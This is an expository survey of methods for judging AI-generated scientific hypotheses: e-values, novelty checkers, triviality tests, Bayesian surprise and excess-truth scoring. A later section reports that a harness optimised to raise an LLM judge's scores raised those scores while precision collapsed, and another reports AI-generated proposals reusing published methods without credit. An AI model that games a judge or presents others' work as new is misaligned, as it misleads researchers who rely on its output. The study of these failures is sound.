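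E-values suit this setting because a laboratory can keep adding experiments and stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient. Two independent yeast experiments with p-values of 0.04 and 0.01 would give e-values whose product is 12.5, enough for a 10% error rate but not for 5%. The laboratory could then decide whether to run a third plate, which would take another 20 hours.

Some physical tests are fast enough to bring back the problem of testing many hypotheses at once. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes agents that design aptamers, short strands of DNA that bind to a target molecule. Each laboratory round tests about 1,000 designed sequences and returns positive or negative feedback on every hypothesis.

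## Novelty: checking a hypothesis against what is already published

A true hypothesis may already be known. This was the case for six of the 20 hypotheses from the robot scientist Adam. A novelty check compares a hypothesis with published work, ideally before the pipeline uses computing or laboratory time on it.

### What a novelty check compares

Few ideas are new in every respect, so a checker needs a rule for how much has to differ. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) divides an idea into its purpose, mechanism (the technical approach), evaluation and application. It counts an idea as novel if its purpose, mechanism or evaluation differs from that of every paper the search returned, if it combines these parts in a new way, or if it applies them in a new domain. *Navigating Ideation Space* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026)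 uses problem, method and findings instead, so an unexpected finding from a familiar experiment also counts as new.

Such rules are easy to satisfy. A proposal to repeat Lukasik and colleagues' label-smoothing experiments, this time on chest X-rays, would count as new because of its application, even if the result would surprise no one.

The opposite problem occurs when different wording makes an old idea look new. For example, "Target softening improves robustness to annotation corruption" is a claim about label smoothing and noisy labels, although it contains neither term. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) describes a real case in which a language model proposed "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a way to estimate how confident another model is in its answers. The method matched one in a 2023 paper step by step, with the paper's "weighted adjacency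 matrix" renamed a "resonance graph". The 2023 paper's authors confirmed the match.

### The standard procedure and where it fails

Most checkers follow roughly the same steps. In Shahid and colleagues' version:

1. A language model extracts the idea's parts and writes search queries from its keywords and from titles that a similar paper might have.
2. The checker sends the queries to Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. It also searches for passages that resemble the whole idea, and for papers similar to any that inspired it.
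3. The checker turns the idea and each paper into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and keeps the 100 nearest papers. A language model then reranks them. Papers that match every part of the idea come first, followed by those with the same application and purpose. The top ten go forward.
4. A final model call compares the idea with those ten titles and abstracts and answers "novel" or "not novel", with reasons. Its prompt includes 15 examples that experts have labelled.

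Breaking a proposal into claims can lose the part that is already published. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) inserted one published contribution into each of 100 new proposals. Their checker, ClaimNov, which splits each proposal into a few claims, ranked the source of the inserted contribution first for only 25 proposals, partly because it sometimes missed the inserted claim or merged it with another. Plain keyword matching on the whole proposal ranked the source first for 74.

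Searching for earlier work is usually the weakest step. In *Navigating Ideation Space*, the best method found only 33% of the relevant earlier papers in its top 30 results, and 48% in its top 90. The same system scored a proposal to use "probabilistic opinion pooling" to answer questions from conflicting evidence at 9.79 out of 10 for novelty, while experts gave it 5.67. The search had not linked the proposal to "linear opinion pooling", the name by which statisticians have long known the technique. When a search finds nothing similar, a checker cannot easily tell whether the idea is new or the search failed.

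Reranking matters because the final comparison covers so few papers. Shahid and colleagues tested reranking on 58 ideas that were known to be old. The full system identified 90% of them as old, but a version that ranked papers by general relevance instead of by matching parts identified only 14%. The two versions' top-ten lists shared eight papers on average, so one or two papers must have decided many of the verdicts. Since all the ideas were old, a checker that called every idea old would have scored 100%.

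A novelty checker can find the right papers and still compare them wrongly with the hypothesis. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, cites a case from *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) in which a model dismissed a new combination because it had found the components in separate papers. A checker can also accept a claimed extension as new when the earlier paper already contains it. *RINI* (2026) describes a method for detecting this.

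A novelty check covers only papers that were available on the day of the search, so a pipeline that runs for months should repeat the check before anyone publishes the result. Researchers who test novelty checkers on past ideas have to exclude later papers, including the published version of the idea itself. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, excludes papers from after the year of submission, but a December paper can still count against one submitted in January of the same year.

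Date filters also cannot remove what a model learned in training. Zyskind gave six models unanswered questions and reading lists, replacing the closest earlier paper on each list with a less related one. Some answers still named the missing paper, and 81% of those were unclear about whether the question was still open, compared with 17% of the other answers.

### Proposals that reuse published work without credit

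Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for sources that 50 AI-generated research documents might have copied. In earlier studies, experts had rated how novel such ideas seemed, which doesn't require searching for a source. Thirty-six of the documents were new proposals written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using an idea generator that Chenglei Si and colleagues released in 2024. The other 14 were examples that the developers of this generator and of The AI Scientist had chosen to publish.

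The experts scored each document from 1 (original) to 5 (a one-to-one match with the method in one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant a significant part came from two or three papers. Gupta and Pruthi counted both 4 and 5 as plagiarism and asked the source papers' authors, who confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. The share was 36% when it included cases in which the authors could not be reached.

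The experts had been told to expect plagiarism, so they may have found too much of it, and the source authors did lower four scores by at least two points. But the experts also had limited time and probably missed some sources. The study had no human-written proposals for comparison, so it cannot show whether AI systems reuse work more often than people do.

The generator's built-in novelty check removes only about 1% of proposals. To find out why such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, then tested several detectors:

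| Detector | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Model given the source paper | 89% | 89% |
| Model that has to search for the source | 69% | 51% |
| Model relying on memory alone | 33% | 1% |

Both models usually recognised a disguised paper when they were given the original alongside it, so most of the misses happened because the search didn't find the original. In a smaller test of 36 papers, Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, found none of the sources. Real proposals are probably harder to catch, because each of these disguised papers had only one source.

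Passing a novelty check is therefore limited evidence of originality. If 24% of proposals reused earlier work and a checker caught 51 to 69% of those with no false alarms, 9 to 13% of the proposals that passed would still be reused work. The reuse need not be intentional. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that missing attribution is built into the way language models generate text. A researcher who runs a reused proposal in good faith could publish someone else's method.

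### How well checkers agree with experts

Shahid and colleagues tested their final comparison step on 32 ideas, of which experts had labelled 19 novel and 13 not novel. The checker agreed with the experts on 26, an accuracy of 0.81. Always answering "novel" would have scored 0.59, so they also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the checker assigned its labels at random, in the same proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The published precision and recall imply that the checker called 23 ideas novel and nine not novel, so

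$$p_e = \frac{23}{32}\cdot\frac{19}{32} + \frac{9}{32}\cdot\frac{13}{32} \approx 0.54, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.81 - 0.54}{1 - 0.54} \approx 0.59.$$

The same figures imply that the checker rejected one of the 19 novel ideas and accepted five of the 13 old ones. That is a high miss rate for a tool meant to catch old ideas, especially since the test supplied the ten closest papers, so the checker did not have to find them. With 32 ideas, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 0.65 to 0.91. The prompt from Si and colleagues' generator got 25 ideas right on the same test, one fewer than the checker. The two experts who labelled the test also labelled the examples in the checker's prompt, which may have given the checker an advantage.

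*Navigating Ideation Space* uses separate embeddings for problem, method and findings, trained on 259,340 AI papers. The system measures how far each part of an idea lies from its nearest match and combines the distances into one score. On 93 ideas with expert novelty ratings, its Spearman correlation with the experts was 0.384, where 1 means the two rankings are in the same order and 0 means they are unrelated. GPT-5 Mini, a small general-purpose model given only a prompt, reached 0.385, and the larger GPT-5.2 reached 0.459. The specialised method didn't rank ideas better than either GPT model, but it does show which earlier paper lies closest to each part of an idea.

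Experts disagree about novelty. Pairs of experts who rated the same idea in this dataset differed by an average of 1.8 points on a ten-point scale and gave the same score only 20% of the time. The developers suggest a correlation of 0.37 is therefore close to the practical limit. However, GPT-5.2 did better on the same ratings, and the average of several experts' ratings is a more stable target than one expert's rating.

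Schopf and Färber (2026) introduced a much larger test, RINoBench, in *Is this Idea Novel?* It contains 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2022 and 2023. They kept only papers whose reviewers gave similar ratings, and converted each paper's average rating into a grade from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). A language model condensed each paper into a short statement of its idea. The models being tested received this statement with about 25 related abstracts and had to predict the grade and justify it.

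The main metric, macro-F1, combines precision and recall for each grade and averages the five results, so rare grades count as much as common ones. The best of seven models, GPT-5, scored 17.2 out of 100. Random guessing would score about 18.5, given the distribution of grades in the test set. The best models had an average error of 0.93 grades, while always answering 3 would give an average error of 0.86. No model correctly identified any of the ideas with a grade of 1.

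Yet the models' reasons resembled those of the reviewers. GPT-5's justifications included about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known. The models could describe the overlap with earlier work but failed to give the right grade. This may be partly because the ICLR reviewers had rated "novelty and significance" together, so a model that correctly judged novelty alone could still disagree with them.

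Zyskind later averaged ratings from several newer models and used graded examples to learn to convert the averages into reviewers' grades. This raised macro-F1 to 24.3, which is still low. RINoBench is also becoming less suitable for testing new models, because its papers are now in their training data. Zyskind found signs that models recognised 72% of the highest-graded ideas but only 33% of the lowest-graded. In ordinary answers, models were more likely to call the highest-graded ideas already studied, probably because they remembered the papers that had introduced them.

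### Asking whether someone has already done it

Models do better when asked the narrower question of whether someone has already studied a research question. Zyskind took 40 questions that published papers had answered and changed one or two core parts of each so that no paper had answered the new version. Six models received the same related papers for both versions, excluding the paper that contained the answer. When asked how likely it was that someone had already studied the question, they gave the studied version in a randomly chosen pair the higher probability 84% of the time. When asked to grade novelty from 1 to 5, they did barely better than chance, at 52%. Some of the success came from memory, so it may not extend to papers the models have never seen.

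Zyskind also tested 40 questions from papers that appeared after the models' training and that reviewers had accepted as new. Asked for a yes or no, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them unstudied. In ordinary answers, it said so plainly for only 8%, and usually described related work as having already answered most of the question. A template that put the yes-or-no judgement first and then listed what the closest paper left open raised the 8% to 95%. A pipeline should therefore record the direct judgement rather than infer it from a discussion of the literature.

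A novelty checker that rejects nearly everything will catch every old idea, so a fair test must also include new ones. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* reports an audit of such checkers using 380 disguised versions of 95 recent papers. Each checker judged every disguised version twice, once with the original paper available for comparison and once without it. The checkers also judged 400 AI-generated ideas that were absent from earlier papers but that researchers later published at least in part.

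| Checker | Disguises rejected, original available | Disguises rejected, original removed | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' generator | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| The AI Scientist (first version) | 100% | 24% | 52% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 95% | 31% | 39% |
| CoI-Agent | 97% | 8% | 4% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| ClaimNov | 97% | 5% | 1.5% |

Suppose a generator proposes 1,000 ideas and 240 are old. At these rates, the first version of The AI Scientist would reject all 240 old ideas and about 390 of the 760 new ones. ClaimNov would reject about 232 old ideas and 11 new ones. ClaimNov rates how fully earlier papers cover each claim, then a stronger model reads the ratings and judges the proposal as a whole. Judging the whole matters because most good research builds on known parts. When the researchers replaced this step with a rule that rejected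 any proposal with one established central claim, the checker rejected 57% of the ideas that were later published.

The audit supplied fixed sets of papers, so it tested the comparison with those papers but not a search of the whole literature. In Gupta and Pruthi's test, models that had to search for the source achieved only 58 to 77% of the detection rate they reached when given it. A similar loss would cut ClaimNov's 97% to between 56 and 74%. The setting also matters for the check from Si and colleagues' generator, which removed about 1% of proposals in its original form but rejected 96% of new ideas in the audit, where the model was newer and the set of papers was different.

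### Does judged novelty predict later impact?

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) tested whether novelty scores identify promising ideas by checking whether high-scoring ideas resembled later work that succeeded. The test used 200 AI-generated ideas. The generator could read papers from before June 2023 for half of them and received only a topic for the rest. Another model, Qwen3-32B, rated each idea's novelty from 1 to 10.

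Jiang then compared the ideas with 27,589 AI papers published between June 2023 and December 2025. A paper counted as a match if its embedding was similar enough to the idea's, and its impact was

$$h = 0.6\,c + 0.4\,v,$$

where $c$ is its citation count, scaled from 0 to 1 across the collection, and $v$ is 1 if it appeared at a leading conference and 0 otherwise. Each idea received the highest $h$ among its matches, or zero if it had none. A leading-conference paper with few citations scores just over 0.4, and the median for ideas generated with access to papers was 0.403. In practice, the measure seems to depend mostly on whether an idea resembled any paper at a leading conference.

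Among the ideas generated with access to papers, judged novelty and impact had a Spearman correlation of −0.29. Among the other 100 ideas, the correlation was −0.14, too weak to distinguish from chance.

Jiang concludes that LLM judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. Some examples fit this. A proposal for a game-theoretic framework for aligning groups of AI agents received an overall rating of 8 out of 10 but was too broad to match any paper. A more specific idea for running image generators more efficiently received 7.33 and matched a paper that was later cited 53 times.

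But novelty and impact are different things, and this way of measuring impact would tend to produce a negative correlation between them even with a perfect judge. Research usually moves in small steps, so an idea close to the papers of early 2023 is also likely to be close to those of 2024. A good judge would give that idea a low novelty score, but the idea would still match later papers. A highly original idea that nobody pursued within 30 months would score zero for impact. Jiang acknowledges this bias toward conformity. The generator's training data also ran until December 2023, so some of its apparent predictions may have come from papers it was trained on.

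The correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations because the study did not independently measure how novel the ideas were in June 2023. Experts could do this by searching the earlier literature for each idea. Other evidence supports both explanations. RINoBench shows that models predict reviewers' grades badly, and the audit of novelty checkers found that some reject many ideas that were new at the time and that researchers later pursued. In support of the other explanation, Zhang and colleagues report that novelty ratings of methods in a set of machine learning competitions had almost no correlation (−0.06) with the methods' performance. A method can be new and ineffective, so even accurate novelty ratings might not predict performance.

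A novelty check is useful for discarding ideas that someone has already published, but there is little reason to rank the remaining ideas by their novelty scores.

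## Triviality: measuring whether a true result was already expected

Even a perfect novelty check would pass a hypothesis that is missing from the literature because nobody thought it worth writing down. Such a hypothesis is trivial if it follows from definitions, restates the experiment's set-up, or is what any informed person would have predicted.

### Quick tests for trivial claims

Label smoothing at a rate of $r = 0.3$ leaves less weight on the labelled class when there are more classes. This claim is trivial because it follows from the smoothing formula, which gives that class a weight of $1 - r + r/K$ when there are $K$ classes. The weight is 0.8 with three classes and 0.73 with ten, and no experiment could contradict this. A quick test for this kind of triviality is to replace the data with random numbers. If the claim still holds, it doesn't depend on the data.

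A less obvious case is the claim that label smoothing makes a classifier less confident on its training pictures. Training loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the labels, so if the smoothed labels give the named class 0.8, a network that fits them perfectly also gives it 0.8, whatever the pictures show. The same claim about test pictures would need an experiment, because the definitions don't determine what the network predicts for new pictures.

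Other claims are true only because of how someone designed the experiment. For example, if the validator switches 20% of the training labels to a wrong class, a classifier that reproduces its training labels exactly will correctly classify only 80% of the training pictures. A pipeline that reports this result is restating the set-up. One way to test for this is to ask someone to calculate the result from the protocol alone. Such restatements are not findings, but they make good controls. Luo and colleagues used one when they flipped test labels to look for leakage.

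The earlier claim that a classifier learns less from half-wrong labels than from correct ones passes both tests, because an algorithm could in principle ignore the wrong labels. Researchers can detect this kind of triviality by asking informed people how likely they think the claim is before they see the result.

Asking people whether they expected a result doesn't work well once they know it, because a known result tends to look obvious. In 1949 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld listed supposed findings from a survey of American soldiers, such as that better-educated men had more neurotic symptoms, and gave reasons to expect each one. He then revealed that the survey had found the opposite in every case. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* describes a website that the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt launched to collect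 predictions of social science results before each study begins.

Whether a result was already expected also depends on when the question is asked. In 2020 it was still unclear whether label smoothing would help with noisy labels. *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (2020) gave a theoretical argument that it does, but left open whether it also helps with clean labels. *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* (2021) cited the benefit for noisy labels as established and raised the question of whether smoothing would also help when the errors are objects wrongly marked as absent from a picture. A forecaster who had read both papers would be less surprised by a positive result than one who had read neither.

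Some pipelines simply instruct a model to avoid trivial claims. *Before the Action* (2026) prompts a model for hypotheses that are "not an obvious restatement or surface-level observation". *StatefulDiscovery* (2026) includes a rubric for an LLM judge that marks down simple correlations and anything a first look at the data had already shown. These instructions may catch restatements, but the *StatefulDiscovery* judge reads each claim together with its supporting output, so it has the same hindsight problem.

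### Blind priors and credit for surprise

A blind prior is the probability a forecaster gives a claim before seeing any result. The simplest surprise score for a true claim is $1 - p$, where $p$ is its blind prior. If forecasters gave the claim about half-wrong labels a 99% chance, its score is 0.01. If they gave the noisy-label hypothesis a 40% chance and it turns out to be true, its score is 0.6.

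This score has an obvious weakness, which is that false claims cost nothing. A claim with a correct prior of $p$ earns $p(1-p)$ on average, so a generator could collect 0.25 per claim by proposing an endless supply of coin flips. Charging $p$ for each false claim removes this incentive. Write $T = 1$ for a true claim and $T = 0$ for a false one. The score is then $T - p$, and its average is

$$p(1-p) - (1-p)p = 0.$$

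The generator can now beat zero only if its claims hold more often than the forecaster expected.

This works only if the forecaster is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims it rates at 70% are true. Language models are often poorly calibrated. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that they give probabilities too close to 50% on yes-or-no questions and overestimate effects in social science experiments. If a model gives 60% to claims that hold 90% of the time, those claims score 0.3 on average, even though they were highly predictable. Researchers can correct for this by comparing the model's past probabilities with what happened.

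### AutoDiscovery and changes in belief

A system can measure how much the evidence changes a model's belief in a hypothesis, instead of comparing a forecast with the truth. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) calls the size of this change Bayesian surprise. It describes a system that receives a dataset but no research question, and searches for hypotheses whose test results produce high Bayesian surprise.

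To measure belief, the system asks GPT-4o 30 times whether a hypothesis is true. It then runs an analysis, shows the model the results and asks 30 more times. If $k_0$ answers were "true" before the results and $k_1$ afterwards, the average beliefs are

$$\mu_{\text{before}} = \frac{1 + k_0}{32}, \qquad \mu_{\text{after}} = \frac{1 + k_0 + k_1}{62}.$$

The second formula includes the earlier answers to combine the new evidence with the old belief. Suppose 24 of 30 answers are "true" before the analysis and 3 of 30 afterwards. The average belief falls from 0.78 to 0.45, and the system counts a surprise because the average has crossed 0.5. Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full distributions of belief after and before the analysis, which measures how much the first differs from the second.

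The rule makes it difficult to overturn a firm belief. If all 30 answers were "true" at first and only one is "true" after the results, the average belief is still 0.52, so the system counts no surprise even though nearly all the answers have changed. In February 2026 the team added a setting for how much the evidence counts and replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one that grows with the change in average belief.

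Combining the model's new answers with its earlier ones preserves some of its initial belief. In one check, GPT-4o began with a belief of 0.96 that health strongly predicts lifespan. After it read 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its new answers averaged 0.51, as if it had no initial belief. The explicit formula for combining the answers gave 0.74.

AutoDiscovery treats the search as a tree in which each new hypothesis builds on earlier ones. It chooses where to continue by giving each branch a score,

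$$\frac{\text{surprises in the branch}}{N} + C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N}},$$

where $N$ counts visits to the branch, $N_{\text{parent}}$ counts visits to the point it grew from, and $C$ controls how strongly the search favours neglected branches. With 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, this method found 5 to 29% more surprises than simpler ways of searching, and did best on 17 of the datasets.

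People with master's or doctoral degrees in technical subjects were also surprised by 67% of the hypotheses scored as surprising for the model. When the search instead used the model's direct answers about whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, the figures were 11%, 15% and 21% respectively. But the human raters found the hypotheses from all four searches about equally interesting and useful.

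### When a surprise is a mistake

A surprising result is more likely to be wrong than an expected one, just as precision falls when fewer of the tested hypotheses are true. A surprise is even less reliable when it comes from a failed test of a hypothesis that was expected to be true. Suppose 100 hypotheses, 90 of them true, are tested with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. On average, the tests miss 18 of the true hypotheses and correctly find no effect for 9.5 of the 10 false ones, so about two-thirds of the failures are true hypotheses. This matters for AutoDiscovery because most of its surprises were hypotheses that the model rated as probably true before the analysis and probably false after it. Annotators from the team judged 98% of a sample of experiments to be valid and faithfully coded, but a valid experiment can still be too small to detect an effect.

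Ai2, the research institute that helped develop AutoDiscovery, has followed up at least one of the system's surprising results. In a large public dataset, AutoDiscovery found more immune activity than expected in invasive lobular carcinoma, a type of breast cancer that doctors had thought provoked little immune response. According to Ai2 (2026), researchers then found the same pattern in a separate group of patients and saw immune cells around tumours in laboratory samples. This is good evidence for that result, but it doesn't show how many of the system's other surprising results would pass the same checks.

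Surprises can also be redundant. If a pipeline has just found that smoothing helps at 20% noise, the same result at 22% should not count as another surprise, but AutoDiscovery asked the model about each hypothesis without mentioning earlier findings. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, gave the model the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results before asking for its prior. The number of surprises fell by about 37% overall. The extra information removed 53.5% of the original surprises but added new ones equal to 16% of the original number, because earlier results were sometimes misleading. Experts agreed that earlier results would have helped to predict 13 of 44 surprises in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

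Rewarding the search with the corrected measure did not by itself change how many real surprises it found. That number rose by about 31% when the system skipped hypotheses that earlier results already bore on and preferred those least like anything tested so far.

### Excess truth, with every answer known

Bayesian surprise needs no ground truth, so it works on open questions but cannot distinguish a discovery from an error. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, instead chose a setting where they could look up whether each possible hypothesis was true.

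Yang and Shi used two public tables of machine learning results. NAS-Bench-201 lists the accuracy of all 15,625 versions of a small network building block on three image datasets. Each block has six connections, and each connection carries one of five operations, including one that removes the connection. HPOBench covers 30,000 settings of a simpler network, and Yang and Shi used its results on three prediction tasks.

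Each hypothesis in this study is about how a condition alters the effect of a change, such as "switching connection 2 to a 3×3 convolution helps less when connection 0 is absent." To check it, a program computes the average effect of the change over all blocks that meet the condition and subtracts the average effect over all other blocks. Like $D$ in the label-smoothing experiment, the result is a difference between two gains. On NAS-Bench-201, a hypothesis counts as true if this difference has the stated direction and is at least 2 percentage points on all three datasets. Of the 1,740 possible hypotheses, 198 are true, so random guessing would have a precision of 11%. On HPOBench, 41 of the 296 possible hypotheses are true.

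A panel of other language models rated every possible claim without seeing the tables. Yang and Shi then calibrated the ratings against the truth, which they could do because they knew all the answers. A run's score is its excess truth,

$$R = \sum (T - \pi),$$

where $\pi$ is the calibrated prior and the sum covers all distinct claims in the run. Take a run with three claims:

| Claim | Prior $\pi$ | $T$ | $T - \pi$ |
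|---|---|---|---|
| True and expected | 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 |
| True and doubted | 0.30 | 1 | 0.70 |
| False but expected | 0.97 | 0 | −0.97 |

The total is $R = 0.10 + 0.70 - 0.97 = -0.17$. Two of the three claims are true, but the panel expected 2.17 to be, so the run did slightly worse than expected. When a widely expected hypothesis fails, as the third claim did, AutoDiscovery can count the failure as a surprise, but excess truth penalises the generator for proposing the hypothesis.

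### Drafting thirty claims and keeping ten

Yang and Shi compared a single request for ten claims with various harnesses, meaning the prompts, roles and rules around the model. A language model acting as an optimiser designed some of these harnesses. One of them requests 30 claims and then, in a separate call, keeps ten that the generator rates at least 55% likely but predicts other models will rate below 50%.

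With Claude Sonnet on NAS-Bench-201, this raised $R$ by 1.77 per run over the single request, and precision rose from 0.79 to 0.83. The harness used more than three times as many tokens, the units in which models process text, so Yang and Shi also tested other ways of choosing ten claims from 30:

| Way of choosing ten claims | $R$ per run | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Single request for ten | 1.10 | 0.79 |
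| Random ten from the 30 | 1.32 | 0.75 |
| The ten most likely to be true | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| The optimiser's rule | 2.87 | 0.83 |

The larger pool alone therefore explains little of the gain. In a new set of 30-claim drafts from the same prompt, choosing the claims most likely to be true did worse than choosing at random, because the panel expected those claims too. The optimiser's rule kept more claims about interactions between two working connections. Only 7% of all such claims are true, but 77% of those it kept were.

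How the rule achieves this is unclear. Yang and Shi separately asked Sonnet for its own blind ratings. It rated only 27% of the claims it had kept at 55% or higher, compared with 45% of those it had dropped, so it was apparently not following the rule as written. Even so, it favoured true claims that the panel doubted.

Of the 1.77-point improvement, 1.04 points came from credit for true claims and 0.73 from avoiding false claims that the panel expected to be true. The largest single contribution came from avoiding the claim about connections 2 and 0 quoted above, which has a calibrated prior of 0.97. It is false only because the difference on one dataset was 1.93 points instead of the required 2. Sonnet often proposed it when asked directly for ten claims, losing 0.97 points each time. Avoiding such a near miss is useful, but most people wouldn't call it a surprising discovery.

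A few such claims account for much of the gain. The harness produced 240 claims over 24 runs, but only 93 were distinct. When Yang and Shi removed the ten that contributed most to the gain, the advantage over the single request fell to only 0.07 per run. Resampling only the runs gives a 90% interval of 1.30 to 2.25 for the gain. If the claims are also treated as a sample from a larger set, the interval widens to 0.38 to 3.30. This wider interval still excludes zero, but it includes zero when Sonnet's own ratings replace the panel's.

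All this evidence comes from one generator on one table. For claims from GPT-6 Astra, the same rule beat choosing the most likely claims on NAS-Bench-201 but not on HPOBench.

Another way to find unexpected truths is to run some experiments first. GPT-6 Astra designed 100 small tests, read the results and then proposed its claims. It scored higher than when it received the same tests with shuffled results or no results, so it was using the results. But on HPOBench, asking for 40 claims and keeping the ten likeliest did about as well with fewer resources. On NAS-Bench-201, precision fell from 0.69 to 0.50, a large drop given that the tests could read near-exact values from the answer table.

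### Optimising for an LLM judge

Yang and Shi also tried using an LLM judge to compare harnesses. Their optimiser searched for a harness that would raise the sum of Claude Opus's ratings for novelty and quality, each out of ten. The search used Sonnet on NAS-Bench-201. They then tested the winning harness with three generators on both tables.

| Table and generator | Judge's score | Precision | Change in $R$ |
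|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201, Sonnet | n/a | 0.79 → 0.43 | +0.88 |
| NAS-Bench-201, Opus | 8.25 → 8.88 | 0.87 → 0.28 | −2.24 |
| NAS-Bench-201, GPT | 8.04 → 8.63 | 0.69 → 0.26 | +1.04 |
| HPOBench, Sonnet | 8.12 → 9.17 | 0.82 → 0.43 | −0.89 |
| HPOBench, Opus | 8.17 → 9.96 | 0.90 → 0.42 | −1.69 |
| HPOBench, GPT | 8.33 → 8.63 | 0.89 → 0.35 | −0.87 |

The judge's score rose in every direct comparison the researchers had, and precision fell by 46 to 68%. They scored the first pair only later, and the judge scored the optimised harness higher there too.

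Part of the loss comes from the harness's instructions, which banned two kinds of claim "because experts find them obvious". Those were the two kinds most often true. On NAS-Bench-201, for example, claims about which operation a change replaces are true 27.5% of the time, compared with 6.7% for claims about interactions between two working connections.

The optimised harness also made the models worse at choosing among claims of the same type. On HPOBench, 35 to 43% of its claims were true, compared with 80 to 96% when the same models made claims of that type in response to a single request.

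When GPT-6 Astra replaced Opus as judge, it rated the optimised claims higher for novelty but lower for quality, so their total score rose only slightly. Yang and Shi also tested the harness on a private table from another field, where about 3% of possible claims are true. The judge's score rose from 6.63 to 8.75, while precision fell from 40% to 3%, no better than guessing. They did only eight runs per condition on this table and treat the result as descriptive. They also optimised only one harness for the judge, in a single search, so the study shows that such optimisation can sharply reduce precision, but not how often it does.

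Excess truth ($R$) alone would not have caught the problem. It rose for Sonnet and GPT on NAS-Bench-201 because the panel also doubted most of the false claims, so they subtracted little from the score. Suppose ten claims each have a prior of 0.2 and three are true, so $R = 3 - 2 = 1$. Another ten each have a prior of 0.7 and seven are true, so $R = 7 - 7 = 0$. The first set scores higher although most of its claims are false. Yang and Shi therefore count a rise in $R$ as an improvement only if precision stays at or above 80% of its level in the comparison runs. The harness that keeps ten of 30 claims meets this condition, but the one optimised for the judge fails it in all six cases.

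### A surprise metric that worked in one direction

Yang and Shi's first surprise metric was faulty, and it misled them through three rounds of tests whose criteria they had fixed in advance. The panel had rated only the probability that a change has a *higher* effect under the condition. For claims of a *lower* effect, Yang and Shi subtracted that probability from 100%.

Subtracting the prior for a higher effect from 100% to get the prior for a lower one ignores the possibility of no meaningful difference. Suppose a panel gives 25% to a higher effect, 25% to a lower one and 50% to neither. The subtraction assigns the lower effect a prior of 75%, so it looks expected even though the panel doubted it. The original metric counted true claims with a prior below 50%. For the Claude generators, no true claim of a lower effect qualified, although such claims made up more than half of all true claims.

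The fault produced a false finding that Opus proposed more surprising truths, 2.12 per run instead of 1.08, when it read experimental results first. Nearly all of the rise came from a shift toward claims of a higher effect, the only kind that could score. An outside audit found the problem, and the gain disappeared once the panel rated all three outcomes. The optimiser had also used the faulty metric to design the harness that drafts 30 claims, but the researchers later measured that harness's gain with the corrected score.

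Yang and Shi fixed the criteria in advance, which kept them from adjusting the analysis to suit the results but also committed them to the faulty metric. Counting the true claims that could earn credit in each direction would have revealed the flaw before any run.

For the label-smoothing hypothesis, a forecaster should likewise give separate probabilities for three outcomes: smoothing gains at least 1 point more on noisy labels than on clean ones, it gains at least 1 point more on clean labels than on noisy ones, or the two gains differ by less than 1 point. If the probabilities are 30%, 15% and 55%, a pipeline that collected only the first and subtracted it from 100% would assign the second outcome a prior of 70% instead of 15%.

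### Surprising to whom?

Even with the right questions, the score depends on which forecasters answer them. Opus's claims on NAS-Bench-201 had an excess truth of 5.15 per run when Claude Haiku, a smaller model, supplied the priors, and 1.03 when GPT-6 Astra did. The claims were the same, but GPT-6 Astra was much better at predicting which were true. A weak panel makes known results look like discoveries, so Yang and Shi recommend forecasters that know at least as much as the generator.

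Yang and Shi did not measure whether any claim would surprise a human expert. Both tables are also public, so the models may have seen them, or papers about them, during training. If the whole panel has memorised a result, its priors will be high and the claim will score low. If only the generator has memorised it, recall will be scored as if it were reasoning. Yang and Shi think recall by the generator alone is less likely to explain the gain from keeping ten claims out of 30, because Sonnet's own blind ratings predicted the truth less well than those of Opus, a member of the panel. A new or private table would give a clearer answer, but they tested only the judge-optimised harness on the one they had.

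## How evaluators score ideas and papers, and whether the scores predict results

An evaluator can score an untested idea, the paper that describes the test, or the measured result. Scoring an untested idea doesn't require running an experiment, but it depends more on guesswork. A pipeline with 1,000 ideas and enough computing time for 20 experiments still has to use such scores to choose which ideas to test.

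### Five kinds of evaluator

| Evaluator | What it observes | What it has to guess or leave open |
|---|---|---|
| One LLM judge with a rubric | The text of an idea or paper | Whether the idea works and the text is accurate |
| Pairwise comparison | Two texts side by side | Which idea works better, and whether either is any good |
| Simulated peer-review panel | A finished paper with its reported results | Whether the stated method produced those results |
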